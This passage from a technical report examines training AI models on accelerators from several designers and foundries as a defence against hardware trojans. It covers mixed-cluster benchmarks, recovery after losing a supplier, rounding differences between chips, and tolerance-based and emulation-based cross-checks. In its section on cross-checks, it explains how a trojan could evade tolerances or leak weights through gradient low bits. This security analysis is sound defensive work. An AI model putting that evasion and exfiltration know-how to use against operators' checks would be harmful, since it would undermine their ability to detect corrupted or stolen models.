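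The mixed cluster could exceed 100% because three of the four chip types didn't have enough memory when they worked separately, and spent time recomputing activations or moving data. In the mixed pipeline, A's chips took the early stages, which need the most memory, so some of the others could stop doing this extra work. In principle, D benefits most, since it has the fastest arithmetic of the four but came third when it worked alone.

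The sum is a sensible baseline for somebody who already owns four small clusters and wants to combine them. It is less useful to a buyer, who could choose one type of chip for the whole cluster. The mixed cluster averaged 111 tokens per second per chip, while type B alone averaged 144, even with recomputation. If that rate held in a larger cluster, 1,024 chips of type B would train about 29% faster than the mixture. A larger cluster of one type could also spread the model over more chips, which might remove the need for recomputation. Tang and colleagues did not test any single type on 1,024 chips.

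With a batch of 2 million tokens, the mixed cluster reached 77% of the sum. Four times as many chips were sharing the same batch, so each had less work and the larger pipeline was harder to keep busy. Identical chips would also have lost some speed for this reason, so mixing does not explain the whole 23% shortfall. Developers of large models generally use large batches, so the 104% result is more relevant.

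### Eight AMD and eight NVIDIA GPUs

In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) at the company Zettabyte tested two makes of GPU that an American laboratory could buy. They connected a server with eight NVIDIA H200s to one with eight AMD MI325Xs, transferred data between them in nearly the same way as HetCCL, and gave each make one of two pipeline stages. The AMD GPUs ran 15 of the 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 12 of the 28 layers of a slightly smaller Qwen model.

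For Llama, the mixed system reached 98.2% of the NVIDIA baseline's throughput and beat the AMD baseline by 0.9%. For Qwen, it reached 94.4% of the NVIDIA baseline and beat the AMD one by 2.3%. These figures make sense only as throughput per GPU, because the mixed system had 16 GPUs and each baseline was a single server with eight. If they were totals, adding eight AMD GPUs would have made the NVIDIA server slower. Hu and colleagues also tried to maximise throughput per GPU when they divided the layers.

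On that reading, the results imply that AMD's server alone ran at about 97% of NVIDIA's speed for Llama and 92% for Qwen. The average of the two makes would then be 98.7% and 96.1%, so mixing reduced speed by about 0.5% and 1.8%. These figures measure the effect of mixing better than the headline figures do, because if AMD's GPUs are slower, a half-AMD system would be slower than an all-NVIDIA one anyway.

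This result is encouraging, but the system was very small. A two-stage pipeline is easy to balance, and the models were small enough to train without tensor parallelism. Development was also difficult, which the final figures don't show. Although AMD's and NVIDIA's libraries have similar commands, training often hung, and the team had to do a lot of debugging to make it stable over the 500 steps of the test.

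The system was also not very diverse. All 16 NICs were NVIDIA's BlueField-3, so a trojan in that design would have been in both servers, with access to the memory of both makes of GPU. TSMC fabricates both GPUs. The test is good evidence that AMD's accelerators work with another company's NICs, but it didn't examine whether two makes of NIC can carry the same run.

### Unequal batches instead of uneven layers

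Moving layers between chips is a crude way to balance them, because adding or removing one layer in a five-layer stage changes its work by 20%. It also fails when a faster chip has no more memory than a slower one. *ETH* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with two versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B. One computes about 1.2 times as fast as the other, but both have 64 gigabytes of memory. In the paper's largest model, balancing by layers left up to 32% of the computing power idle.

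Their solution is to run several separate pipelines and give each a different share of the batch. If one pipeline is 1.5 times as fast as another, it can take 600 of every 1,000 sequences while the other takes 400. A larger share doesn't need more memory, because the pipeline processes more micro-batches but still works on the same few at a time. Dividing sequences also allows much finer adjustment than dividing layers, since large runs have far more sequences in a batch than layers in the model. For DeepSeek-V3, the ratio is at least 251 to one.

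The pipelines have to combine their gradients at the end of each step, which is awkward if they divide the layers differently. For example, one accelerator may hold a whole layer that another pipeline splits between two. ETH cuts the gradients into matching blocks before adding them. In tests that each mixed two versions of the Ascend chip, it trained 1.2 to 2 times as fast as two earlier systems that balance by layers.

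The largest ETH run trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips, but Huawei designed them all. The largest published run on accelerators from several designers is probably still that of Tang and colleagues (2025), which used 2,432 chips of two types. Nobody seems to have published a larger one in 2026. Two of those researchers have since worked on *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a networking conference paper that presents a system for unlike clusters that don't train in step.

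Real training runs are much larger. The Chinese company Meituan trained LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM*. That is about 20 times as many chips as in the largest mixed test. No part of H2's method would obviously fail at that size, but hangs like those Hu and colleagues had to fix would presumably be harder to trace among 50,000 chips than among 16.

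### The easiest layout needs every supplier

Tang et al. and Hu et al. both give each make of chip its own pipeline stages, because stages exchange data by simple transfers that are easy to program for any pair of chips. A fast AllReduce across makes is harder to program because it has to suit the hardware on both sides. Giving each make its own stages also limits leaks, but it makes every pipeline depend on every supplier.

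Building each pipeline from a single make of chip removes this dependence. Yu and colleagues tested such a layout for five models of up to 13 billion parameters on a mix of NVIDIA A100 and RTX 3090 GPUs, with only one type of GPU in each pipeline. For two of the models, this layout was as fast as ETH's best plan. For the other three, ETH's plan was 1.17 to 1.36 times as fast.

NVIDIA designed both GPUs, but TSMC fabricated the A100 and Samsung the RTX 3090, so the test happens to cover the case that matters most here, one training run on chips from two foundries. The A100 has almost four times the computing power and more than three times the memory of the RTX 3090, which is a gaming GPU. Current NVIDIA and AMD accelerators differ much less, so the penalty for keeping them in separate pipelines would probably be smaller.

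Training groups of accelerators separately and merging their copies of the weights avoids most of the difficulties with both transfers and balancing. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, each group sends only one twenty-fourth of its weights at each step to the central program that merges the copies. No AllReduce runs across makes, and the traffic is so light that copying it through the host hardly matters.

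The merging program still has to deal with differences in speed. In the test with two types of TPU, the slowest group was 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers added 10% random variation. When the program waited for all eight groups, the cluster spent 84% of its time on useful work. When it merged as soon as one group was ready, that rose to 100%, but the model's average score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 on text tasks and from 37.6 to 25.7 on image tasks. A short waiting period, which let most groups catch up, raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0 without any idle time. However, the model had only 2 billion parameters, and Google designed both chips.

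| Each make has | What crosses between makes | How the operator balances the work | Largest test with several makes | If one make stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own pipeline stages | Activations and their gradients, for every micro-batch | Uneven layers | 2,432 chips, two types | Every pipeline stops |
| Whole pipelines | Gradients, once per update | Unequal shares of the batch | 32 accelerators, two makes | The others need a new division of the batch |
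| A separately trained copy | A fraction of the weights at each step | Little balancing needed, since copies run at their own speed | None; two types of TPU | The others continue |

The figure of 32 accelerators in the second row comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 16 NVIDIA GPUs and 16 accelerators from another manufacturer. One of their configurations had no pipeline stages, so the two kinds of chip must have combined gradients directly.

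### Re-planning after losing a supplier

If an operator gives each of three makes of chip a third of the pipeline and one make stops working, the operator has to divide the whole model again among the chips that still work, even if it adds spare chips of the other two makes.

If a cluster has 12 pipelines of 96 accelerators, with 32 from each of three makes, losing one make leaves 768 accelerators, enough for eight pipelines of 96. Each accelerator then holds about as much of the model as before, so memory isn't a problem as long as the surviving makes have as much as the lost one. But almost every accelerator has to switch to different layers, and each pipeline has to process 1.5 times as many micro-batches to keep the batch size the same.

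H2's search for the new division takes only seconds, and ETH's took about 200 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. Moving the weights can also be quick. *Hetu v2* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rearranges a running job without restarting it, by sending each part of the model directly from the GPUs that have it to those that now need it. For a 32-billion-parameter model on up to 48 NVIDIA GPUs, this took 10 to 15 seconds, compared with 70 to 95 seconds for the usual restart from a checkpoint.

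This shortcut fails when no surviving GPU has a copy of some part of the model, and Hetu v2 then goes back to the checkpoint. This happens when the lost make was the only one running certain stages. Li and colleagues removed at most eight GPUs at a time and never all of one type, so they did not test the loss of a whole make.

Returning to a checkpoint need not cause a long delay, though. A 2-trillion-parameter model in training takes up 16 to 40 terabytes, and storage that delivers 100 gigabytes per second could read that in three to seven minutes. If the operator saves a checkpoint every half hour, the run also loses 15 minutes of work on average. Including the restart itself, the interruption could be over within an hour.

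The run would then continue at a lower speed. Tang and colleagues' test of types A, B and C without D gives an estimate of the slowdown. With a batch of 6 million tokens, those three processed about 91,000 tokens per second, 80% of the rate for all four with a batch of 8 million. Losing A would slow the run more, since A has 43% of the cluster's memory and the others would probably have to go back to recomputing activations. If B, C and D only matched the sum of their separate speeds, the cluster would keep about 65% of its throughput.

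An hour is realistic only for an operator who has prepared the new plan in advance. Hu and colleagues needed extensive debugging to make one combination of two makes of chip stable, and an operator who first tries a new combination in an emergency could lose days or weeks. HetCCL adds no failure handling to what the makers' libraries provide, so the operator would also need software that detects the missing make and stops the other chips from waiting for it. A sensible precaution would be to run the model for a few hundred steps without each supplier's chips in turn before the main run. With three suppliers, the operator would have three extra plans to test, and would need to retest them after any major software update.

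For an operator concerned only about a halt, such preparation may be better than giving each make of chip whole pipelines. Separate pipelines made training take 1.17 to 1.36 times as long for three of Yu and colleagues' five models. At that rate, a 90-day run would take 105 to 122 days whether or not anyone attacked it, while a rehearsed change of plan would add about an hour, and only if a supplier's chips stopped. But where separate pipelines are just as fast, as they were for the other two models, they are the better choice, because the surviving chips already have the whole model and need only a larger share of the batch.

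## Why unlike chips compute different numbers, and what that does to cross-checks

Accelerators of different makes can get slightly different results from the same text and weights, even if none is faulty. The differences are probably too small to spoil a training run, but they make it harder to catch a trojan that falsifies results, because an operator who compares two makes of chip has to allow for some disagreement.

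### Rounding and the order of addition

A chip stores a fractional number in a fixed number of bits, much like scientific notation with a limited number of digits. FP16, a 16-bit format, has 11 binary digits of precision. Its largest number is 65,504, and the numbers just below that are 32 apart. If a result falls between two of them, the chip rounds it.

Because of this rounding, the order of addition can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in FP16. Adding the first two gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. Adding the last two first gives −65,503, which FP16 can't store, so the chip rounds it to −65,504 and the total is 0.

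Every number in a matrix product is a sum of this kind, often with thousands of terms. In ordinary arithmetic, chips follow the IEEE 754 standard, which fixes how to round each addition. The matrix circuits in accelerators generally don't, because rounding after every addition would take more circuitry. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (Valpey, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that NVIDIA's documentation leaves the order and rounding "unspecified", so researchers have had to work out the details by feeding the chips carefully chosen numbers. An operator could use standard arithmetic everywhere instead, but for some calculations on an A100 or H100 the matrix circuits are at least ten times as fast.

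### How an H100 and an MI300X add

A matrix circuit adds products in batches, adding each new batch to a running total. For each batch, it lines up the numbers with the largest one by shifting the digits of the smaller numbers to the right, and cuts off any digits past a fixed position. It then adds the numbers and converts the result to FP32, a 32-bit format with 23 binary digits after the point.

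Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, compared AMD's MI300X with NVIDIA's H100 and B200. With 16-bit inputs, the chips differ in almost every detail of this procedure:

| | H100 and B200 | MI300X |
|---|---|---|
| Products added per step | 16 | 8 |
| Binary digits kept after the point when lining up products | 25 | 24 |
| When the running total joins | Together with the products | After the products |
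| Final rounding to FP32 | Toward zero | To the nearest number |

The digits beyond the 23rd are the extra alignment bits. NVIDIA's chips have two and AMD's has one.

Suppose the running total is 1 and the next product is 3 × 2⁻²⁵. The exact sum lies three quarters of the way from 1 to the next FP32 number, 1 + 2⁻²³, because 2⁻²³ equals 4 × 2⁻²⁵. The H100 keeps 25 digits, so it loses none of the product when it aligns it with the running total. But its final rounding drops everything after the 23rd digit, which gives 1. The MI300X keeps up to 32 digits of the products' sum when the running total is the larger number, then rounds to the nearest FP32 number, which is 1 + 2⁻²³.

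The H100's answer follows from the rules in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025), and Khattak and colleagues got the MI300X's answer by running these same numbers on the chip itself. They also found that the MI300X returns 1 if the 1 enters as a product rather than as the running total. The chip then cuts the smaller product after 24 digits, which leaves 2⁻²⁴. This puts the sum exactly halfway between two FP32 numbers, and ties round to the one whose last digit is even, which is 1.

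A difference of 2⁻²³ is about one part in 8 million, but it can build up. If a program added this product to the total in 1,000 separate steps, the H100's total would still be 1, and the MI300X's would be 1 + 1,000 × 2⁻²³. The correct answer is 1 + 750 × 2⁻²³. Real products vary, so rounding to the nearest number errs upwards about as often as downwards, whereas rounding toward zero always errs toward zero. In Khattak and colleagues' simulations of one method of matrix multiplication with 16-bit inputs, the B200 had larger errors than the AMD chips, and its errors grew as the sums got longer.

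### Two versions of FP8

Developers also train with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and allow faster arithmetic. One 8-bit format, E4M3 (one sign bit, four exponent bits and three fraction bits), has two versions. The H100 and B200 use the Open Compute Project's version, which has a maximum value of 448. The MI300X uses a version called FNUZ, which has a maximum of 240. AMD changed to the 448 version in its next generation, so this mismatch mainly affects clusters with older AMD chips.

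The same byte represents half as much in FNUZ, the MI300X's format, as in the H100's, so an MI300X would read the H100's byte for 448 as 224. Software can correct this exactly by doubling the scaling factor that normally comes with a block of FP8 numbers. It also has to replace the byte for negative zero, which means "not a number" in FNUZ.

Results can also differ if the chips use different scaling factors. To use the whole range of the FP8 format, software may scale a block of numbers so that the largest becomes the format's maximum. If the largest number is 1, the scaling factor is 448 on the H100 and 240 on the MI300X. A value of 0.3 becomes 134.4 on the H100, which rounds to 128, so the chip effectively stores 0.286. On the MI300X it becomes 72, which FP8 can store exactly. The stored values therefore differ by about 5%. If the scaling factors were instead powers of two, 256 on the H100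 and 128 on the MI300X, both chips would store 0.3 as 0.3125, though this is less accurate than the MI300X's original result.

Accelerators can add FP8 products differently, even when they are two generations from the same designer. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the H100's FP8 circuits keep only 13 binary digits after the point, while the B200's keep 25. If the running total is 1, adding a product of 2⁻¹⁴ changes the total on the B200 and the MI300X but not on the H100.

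### Does it harm training?

These rounding differences should do little harm. Each training step uses a different sample of text, so gradients already vary far more between steps than rounding makes them vary between chips. Accelerators also store many results in BF16, a 16-bit format with only 7 binary digits after the point, in which both answers to the worked sum become 1. In rare cases, a result lies so close to a rounding boundary that one chip rounds it up and the other rounds it down, leaving them almost 1% apart, but neither chip should be consistently higher.

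For H2, Tang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of their four chip types and on an NVIDIA A100, using the same data. At every step, they compared each chip type's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text, with the A100's. The average difference was 0.39% for type A, 0.48% for B, 0.58% for C and 1.22% for D, all under the 1.5% limit they had set.

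This is moderately reassuring. The average ignores the sign of each difference, so type D may have been sometimes better and sometimes worse than the A100 or, more worryingly, slightly worse throughout. It would also help to know how much two A100 runs with different random seeds would have differed. Each of these runs used only one type of chip, and for the mixed runs with 100 billion parameters, Tang and colleagues reported speed but no loss curve.

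Hu and colleagues did test mixed training, plotting the loss over 500 steps for their two models on NVIDIA GPUs, on AMD GPUs and on both together. For each model, the three curves nearly coincide. This test is more relevant, but the comparison is by eye and the two makes of GPU split the work only by pipeline stage.

Both tests were very short. Tang and colleagues write that pre-training often takes millions of steps, and 300 steps are 0.03% of one million. The loss falls steeply at the start of training, whatever the details of the chips' arithmetic, and a small steady error would have had little time to build up. Sudden jumps in the loss, which sometimes disrupt large runs, may also appear only after many thousands of steps. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so it could hide a decline in one skill, such as arithmetic.

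Better evidence on longer runs is scarce. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* tested training with two types of TPU and compared the finished models, but both chips came from Google. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between a full-length run on two designers' accelerators and the same run on one designer's. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on Chinese accelerators, which is encouraging because it suggests that a large model can be trained using only arithmetic that differs from NVIDIA's.

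If two makes of accelerator each hold a full copy of the model and update it separately, their copies can drift apart even when both start from exactly the same summed gradient. The update may involve division and square roots, which the two makes can approximate differently. A single-make cluster avoids this danger. A mixed cluster can prevent the drift by having one accelerator calculate each new weight and send it to the others.

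Reinforcement learning may be more sensitive to rounding differences than ordinary training. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Operators often use some accelerators to write the answers and others to train. The training software compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it. If the two jobs run on different makes of chip, the software may treat a rounding difference as a change in the model. Suppose rounding shifts the logarithm of each token's probability by 0.001. If the shifts all have the same sign, the probability of a 10,000-token answer changes by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If their signs are random, it changes by only about 10%. Engineers have already had trouble with this on identical GPUs, when the programs for writing and training added numbers in different orders.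 Little evidence has been published on how much worse the problem gets with two makes of chip.

### Cross-checks with a tolerance

The rounding differences matter more for security, because an operator who repeats a calculation on a second chip would ideally require every bit to match. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested when exact matches are possible. Ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same type of NVIDIA GPU gave identical results. An H100 and an H200, which have the same arithmetic, also matched each other, but an A100 and an H100 did not.

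Exact comparison therefore works between the chips most likely to share a trojan, but fails between chips from different designers, whose correct answers don't match exactly. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that gets repeatable results by allowing only one GPU architecture, which would defeat the purpose of a cross-check here.

A single design made at two foundries might avoid this conflict. Khattak and Mikaitis report that the matrix circuits of NVIDIA's A100, made by TSMC, and A2, made by Samsung, behave identically. Cankaya nevertheless got different results from an A100 and an A40, another Samsung-made GPU of the same generation, probably because NVIDIA's software used a different order of addition on each. An operator who made such chips add in the same order could probably compare their results bit for bit.

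The simplest way to compare chips with different arithmetic is to set a tolerance, so that the operator accepts two results if they differ by no more than correct chips normally would. *DiFR* (2025), which presents a method for checking the output of language models, likewise argues that exact comparison is enough when hardware and software are fixed, but that a check across several types of GPU has to be statistical.

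The tolerance can be narrow if the operator checks small pieces of work. Differences tend to grow as they pass through the layers of a model, so a check on the final output has to allow for all of them. *TAO* (2025) instead sets a separate tolerance for each operation, such as one matrix multiplication. Both chips would start each operation from the same input, and the operator would learn which operation went wrong. *TAO* checks finished models, but the same idea should work for parts of a training step.

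A tolerance still catches the large errors that would quickly ruin a run, such as the parameters that jumped by more than 10 million on Meta's cluster, but an attacker who knows the limit could stay within it. Suppose correct chips differ by up to 0.1% and the operator accepts 0.2%. A trojan could then shift a result by 0.1% and never fail a check. If it always shifted results in the same direction, its errors would accumulate, while rounding errors would largely cancel. Over 10,000 steps, the trojan's errors would add up to 10,000 times a single error, compared with about 100 times for random errors of the same size.

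Someone who alters a mask at a foundry would find it hard to do anything precise this way, because they don't know which model the chip will train or where a given weight will be. Later training steps would also partly correct a consistent error in one direction. Making the model somewhat worse seems more feasible than planting a chosen behaviour. But Badash and colleagues point out that nobody has shown such tolerances are safe against deliberate attack.

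The operator can narrow the gap by checking the average difference as well as the size of each difference. If correct results typically differ by 0.1% in random directions, a steady shift of 0.01% would stand out after about 1,000 comparisons. The H100's rounding toward zero also produces a steady shift, so the operator would first have to measure the normal shift for each pair of chips. If a trojan were active during that measurement, the baseline would include its effect.

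Tolerances also help an attacker leak data. A trojan that hid model weights in the lowest bits of gradients would change each number by about as much as rounding does, so a comparison that tolerates rounding differences would accept the change, although an exact one would reveal it. Cankaya notes that statistical checks can limit how much data an attacker hides this way but can't reduce it to zero.

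### Predicting the exact answer

An independent chip can check an accelerator's results bit for bit. If researchers know exactly how an H100 rounds and adds, they can write a program that follows the same steps on an ordinary processor. The processor is slower but should return the same bits, so any difference means that something is wrong. An operator could therefore check NVIDIA accelerators for false results without buying a second make of accelerator, as long as a different foundry made the processor.

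Such a program has to get very small details right. NVIDIA's matrix circuits were often described as rounding toward zero, but Valpey and colleagues showed that three older generations cut off digits before adding, which can give a different answer. For example, the exact sum of 1 and −2⁻³⁰ is slightly less than 1, and rounding it toward zero gives 1 − 2⁻²⁴. These circuits drop the −2⁻³⁰ before adding and return 1.

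Khattak and Mikaitis therefore wrote a first version of each model from targeted tests, compared it with the GPU on millions of random inputs, and revised it wherever the two disagreed. In one set of FP16 tests, the best earlier models gave the wrong answer for an H100 13% of the time, while the new one was always right. They found one of the remaining mistakes, which involved extremely small numbers, only because a user reported it.

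Khattak and colleagues corrected their model of the MI300X in four rounds. The final model matched the chip in 10 million random tests for each 16-bit format. From this they calculated, with very high confidence, that the model is wrong on at most 1.4 in a million inputs of the kind they tested. That limit may still be too high, because each test was a sum of 16 products, and multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices involves about 4.3 billion such sums. The limit would therefore allow about 6,000 errors in one multiplication. The real number may well be zero, but a test of whole matrix products would be more convincing.

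Researchers have run such tests for NVIDIA's chips. Badash and colleagues exactly reproduced 4,096 × 4,096 matrix products for three generations of GPU. Cankaya emulated complete parts of a language model, including the operations between the matrix multiplications. For one attention block with 4,000 tokens of text, all 71 million intermediate values matched. A full pass through a 36-layer, 4-billion-parameter model also matched an A100 exactly, though with at most 250 tokens.

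None of these models covers NVIDIA's Rubin, AMD's MI455X or Google's TPU 8t, so somebody would have to repeat the work for each new chip. The method would also miss a trojan that was always active, because researchers learn the rules from the chip's own answers and would copy the trojan into the model. A trojan with a rare trigger would almost certainly stay dormant during the tests, so the model would expose it when it acted. A designer could make always-active trojans detectable too by publishing the exact rules, which it must already know.

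### What the emulator has to know

The rules for one step are not enough, because software decides how to divide a large matrix product into steps and how to combine the partial sums. Khattak and Mikaitis don't try to reproduce the order that NVIDIA's libraries use. Cankaya does, and lists what an inspector needs to know:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how the operator divided the model among the chips
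- the versions of all the software, including any custom programs
- the batch size at each pass through the model

Batch size is on the list because NVIDIA's library adds numbers in a different order for matrices of different shapes. In Cankaya's tests, processing a text in a batch with others often changed its results slightly. The changes depended only on the number of other texts, not on their contents.

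Cankaya wrote for inspectors who check a rival's computers under an international agreement and have to get this information from a party they don't trust. An operator who suspects its own chips has an easier job because it runs the software and can record everything. But NVIDIA's library is not open, so Cankaya had to catalogue its choices by querying it for one matrix shape after another. Some of those choices remain unexplained. With 100 tokens of text on an H100, the library used an undocumented method for one multiplication, and 38% of the results didn't match.

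Some programs can't be emulated exactly because many parts of the GPU add to the same total as each one finishes. The order of the additions depends on tiny differences in timing, so even the same chip gives different results on different runs. Cankaya found this in only a few of the programs for running models, but it is more common in training. For instance, FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for attention, adds some gradients this way in the backward pass, though it has a setting that keeps the order the same.

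Fixing the order everywhere may slow training, but perhaps not by much. According to Cankaya, one set of programs whose results don't depend on the batch size reduced throughput by about 20%, while DeepSeek reported very little loss with its own version. Cankaya did not test the backward pass or the sums that accelerators compute together over the network, so exact emulation of a complete training step is still unproven. The operator wouldn't need to emulate the whole cluster, though. It could save the inputs and outputs of one operation on one accelerator and check only that operation.

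### The cost of emulation

Emulation is very slow. On an Apple M4 Pro processor, Badash and colleagues needed between 41 and 53 seconds to compute one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix product, depending on the emulated chip and number format. Emulating BF16 on an H100 took 48 seconds, roughly 350,000 times as long as the H100 itself would take at peak speed (about 0.14 milliseconds). The AMD model took 13 minutes to compute a million short sums, and at that rate one such matrix product would take about 39 days. Khattak and colleagues plan to rewrite the AMD model in a faster programming language.

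An operator can realistically check only a small sample. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 texts of 6,000 tokens each per day, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Three large server processors could do this in a day if emulation added no overhead. Cankaya expects emulation to multiply the work by at least ten, which would take 30 or more processors.

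That looks optimistic given the measured speeds. At the rate Badash and colleagues achieved, the same job would occupy about 15,600 M4 Pro processors for a day. If a large server processor were 20 times as fast, the job would still take 780 of them. Badash and colleagues describe their program as a baseline that others could speed up, for example with GPUs, so the computing actually needed probably lies between the two figures.

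Checking individual numbers takes much less computation than repeating whole calculations. Each number in a matrix product is a separate sum, so the emulator can compute one without the others. At the measured speed, it would take about three seconds to compute a million numbers from a 4,096 × 4,096 product. A single false number would probably go undetected, as with any sampled check.

The choice of processor for the emulator also depends on which foundry the operator distrusts. TSMC makes the H100 and both processors in Cankaya's estimate, the M4 Pro and the AMD server processor. An operator worried about TSMC would have to run the emulator on a processor made elsewhere, such as a server processor from Intel's own factories.

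## Mixing within one cluster compared with keeping separate clusters

The largest AI developers buy accelerators from several designers, but none has said publicly that it trains one frontier model on several kinds at once. They seem to keep each kind in its own clusters and choose a cluster for each job. An operator worried about trojans could do the same, and might get much of the benefit of mixing with less difficulty.

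### What developers do in late 2026

Anthropic (2026) wrote in April that it trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs. It uses more than a million Trainium2 chips from Amazon, its main training partner, and Amazon says one cluster, Project Rainier, has nearly half a million. Converge Digest lists TPUs as Anthropic's second main source of training capacity and lists NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's cloud separately. Anthropic already uses the MI355X from AMD, its newest supplier, and has ordered 2 gigawatts of the MI450 series, with the first gigawatt due in the first half of 2027, according to James (2026), in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*.

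The prospectus that Anthropic published in October for its stock-market listing describes software that assigns workloads to these four kinds of chip across several cloud companies, and that took "years of significant investment to build" (Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Assigning whole workloads to different chips is not the same as splitting one training run between them. Anthropic's statements would be true if it split runs, but also if each run stayed on one kind of chip, or if a model had its first training on Trainium and its reinforcement learning on TPUs.

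OpenAI's list of suppliers is about as long. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) lists NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras and Amazon's cloud, among others. *Why, with 137 competitors already in the field, would OpenAI go custom?* (Peddie) gives the planned amounts as 6 gigawatts of AMD accelerators, 10 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems and 10 gigawatts of chips developed with Broadcom. OpenAI has since agreed to take 457 megawatts of AMD's MI455X from the cloud company TensorWave for six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). Like Anthropic, it has also committed to renting Trainium chips (Perloff, *Amazon’s Nvidia Alternative Starts Winning Over AI Developers*).

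OpenAI seems to divide these chips by type of work. It designed its first chip, Jalapeño, for inference (running finished models). When it signed its AMD deal in October 2025, it still did much of its training on NVIDIA's GPUs, according to Fortune (2025).

The other large American companies also have more than one kind of accelerator. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs and rents out NVIDIA GPUs to cloud customers. Microsoft's Maia 200 is for inference. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on NVIDIA GPUs and also designs its own MTIA chips.

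Chinese laboratories have a stronger reason to mix. US export controls prevent them from buying NVIDIA's best accelerators, so a laboratory may have to combine small batches of whatever it can buy. This probably explains why the largest published experiments that mix chips from several designers are Chinese. But Meituan is not known to have used more than one designer's chips for LongCat-2.0.

### The reasons they give

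Friar says that different chips suit different workloads, and that a credible choice of suppliers helps OpenAI maintain "pricing discipline". Anthropic also mentions matching workloads to chips, better performance and greater resilience for its customers. Its prospectus also lists lower costs and less dependence on any one supplier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own chips partly as a hedge against NVIDIA's dominance, according to Fortune (2025).

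None of these statements mentions hardware trojans. "Resilience" probably means that Claude stays available if one cloud company has an outage or runs short of chips. The choice of suppliers also does little to reduce dependence on a single foundry, since TSMC makes, or reportedly makes, the current chips in all four of Anthropic's accelerator families.

No published security proposal for AI data centres appears to recommend using accelerators from several makers as a defence against trojans. The nearest official precedent is the NSA's rule for classified networks that two layers of encryption should normally come from different manufacturers.

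### Four arrangements

An operator who wants this protection could use a mixed cluster or one of two arrangements that keep suppliers separate. The first is to keep separate single-supplier clusters, each ready to take over the other's training run. The second is to train on one main cluster and recheck a sample of its work on a small group of accelerators from a second foundry.

The table compares these arrangements with a single supplier, again assuming that each foundry has an independent 2% chance of being compromised. The mixed cluster uses three foundries and the last two arrangements use two.

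| Arrangement | Stop | Leak of the whole model | Corrupt | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier throughout | 2%, and no chips are left to continue | 2% | 2%, and identical chips may all agree on the false result | None |
| Mixed cluster | 5.9%, but most chips survive | 5.9% if each make trains whole copies, 0.0008% if each has only its own stages | 5.9% without cross-checks | Complex software and some lost speed |
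| Separate clusters | 2%, and the other cluster takes over | 2%, or 4% once the run has moved | 2% without cross-checks | Each run can use only one cluster |
| Main cluster with a checking group | 2%, and the group is too small to take over | Up to 4%, less if the operator isolates the group | 2%, but the operator will probably notice frequent errors | About 1% more computing to recheck 1% of steps |

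Separate clusters protect against a halt better than a mixed cluster does, because the run depends on only one foundry at a time. In the earlier example of a 90-day run that halts on day 45, a mixed cluster that lost a third of its chips finished 22.5 days late. If a second cluster of the same size were ready, the delay would be only the time needed to move the run.

Keeping separate clusters leaves fewer accelerators for each training run. If an operator divides its accelerators equally between two clusters, a run on one of them takes about twice as long as it would with all the accelerators in a single cluster. This is a serious drawback for a developer that wants to use all its accelerators to train one model. It matters less to companies like Anthropic or OpenAI, which also have to serve customers and run experiments. They can do that work on the second cluster and stop it if they need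 the cluster in an emergency.

To keep the weights secret, the second cluster should store checkpoints in encrypted form and decrypt them only when it needs them. The operator can rehearse a takeover with random weights or an old model, since the speed of the calculation hardly depends on the weights' values. If the developer later serves the model on several makes of chip, keeping the training run on one make protects the model only until release. Claude runs on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, so chips from all three designers have to read the finished weights.

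Moving a run does not repair a corrupted model either, because the false results are already in the checkpoint. But the second cluster can set aside a few accelerators as a checking group. This combination of the last two arrangements is probably the best choice for an operator who already has clusters from two foundries. It gives some protection against both halts and false results, and no training run has to work across two makes of chip.

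### Moving a run to another kind of accelerator

When the second cluster takes over training, it starts from the latest checkpoint. The checkpoint has to contain the weights, the running averages that the training software uses to adjust them, the step number and the position in the training text. Any accelerator can use these numbers, but software often saves them in pieces that match how the first cluster divided the model, so the operator needs a program that rearranges them for the second. The numbers should also be in a format that both makes of accelerator interpret the same way.

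A checkpoint of 40 terabytes, the upper estimate for a 2-trillion-parameter model, would take 53 minutes to copy to the second site over a link of 100 gigabits per second. An operator could therefore copy one every hour and always have a fairly recent checkpoint there. The second site would also need a copy of the training text.

Kernels, the programs that carry out each calculation on the accelerator, such as a matrix multiplication, are harder to port because engineers tune them to one chip's memory and arithmetic circuits. Kernels written in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, don't run on a TPU or on Trainium, and need at least adapting and retuning for AMD's chips. Kernels are also harder to write when the chip's designer discloses less about it. According to Semafor, Anthropic hired engineers to reverse-engineer the instruction set of NVIDIA's GPUs, whereas Amazon agreed to open up the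 instruction set of Trainium2.

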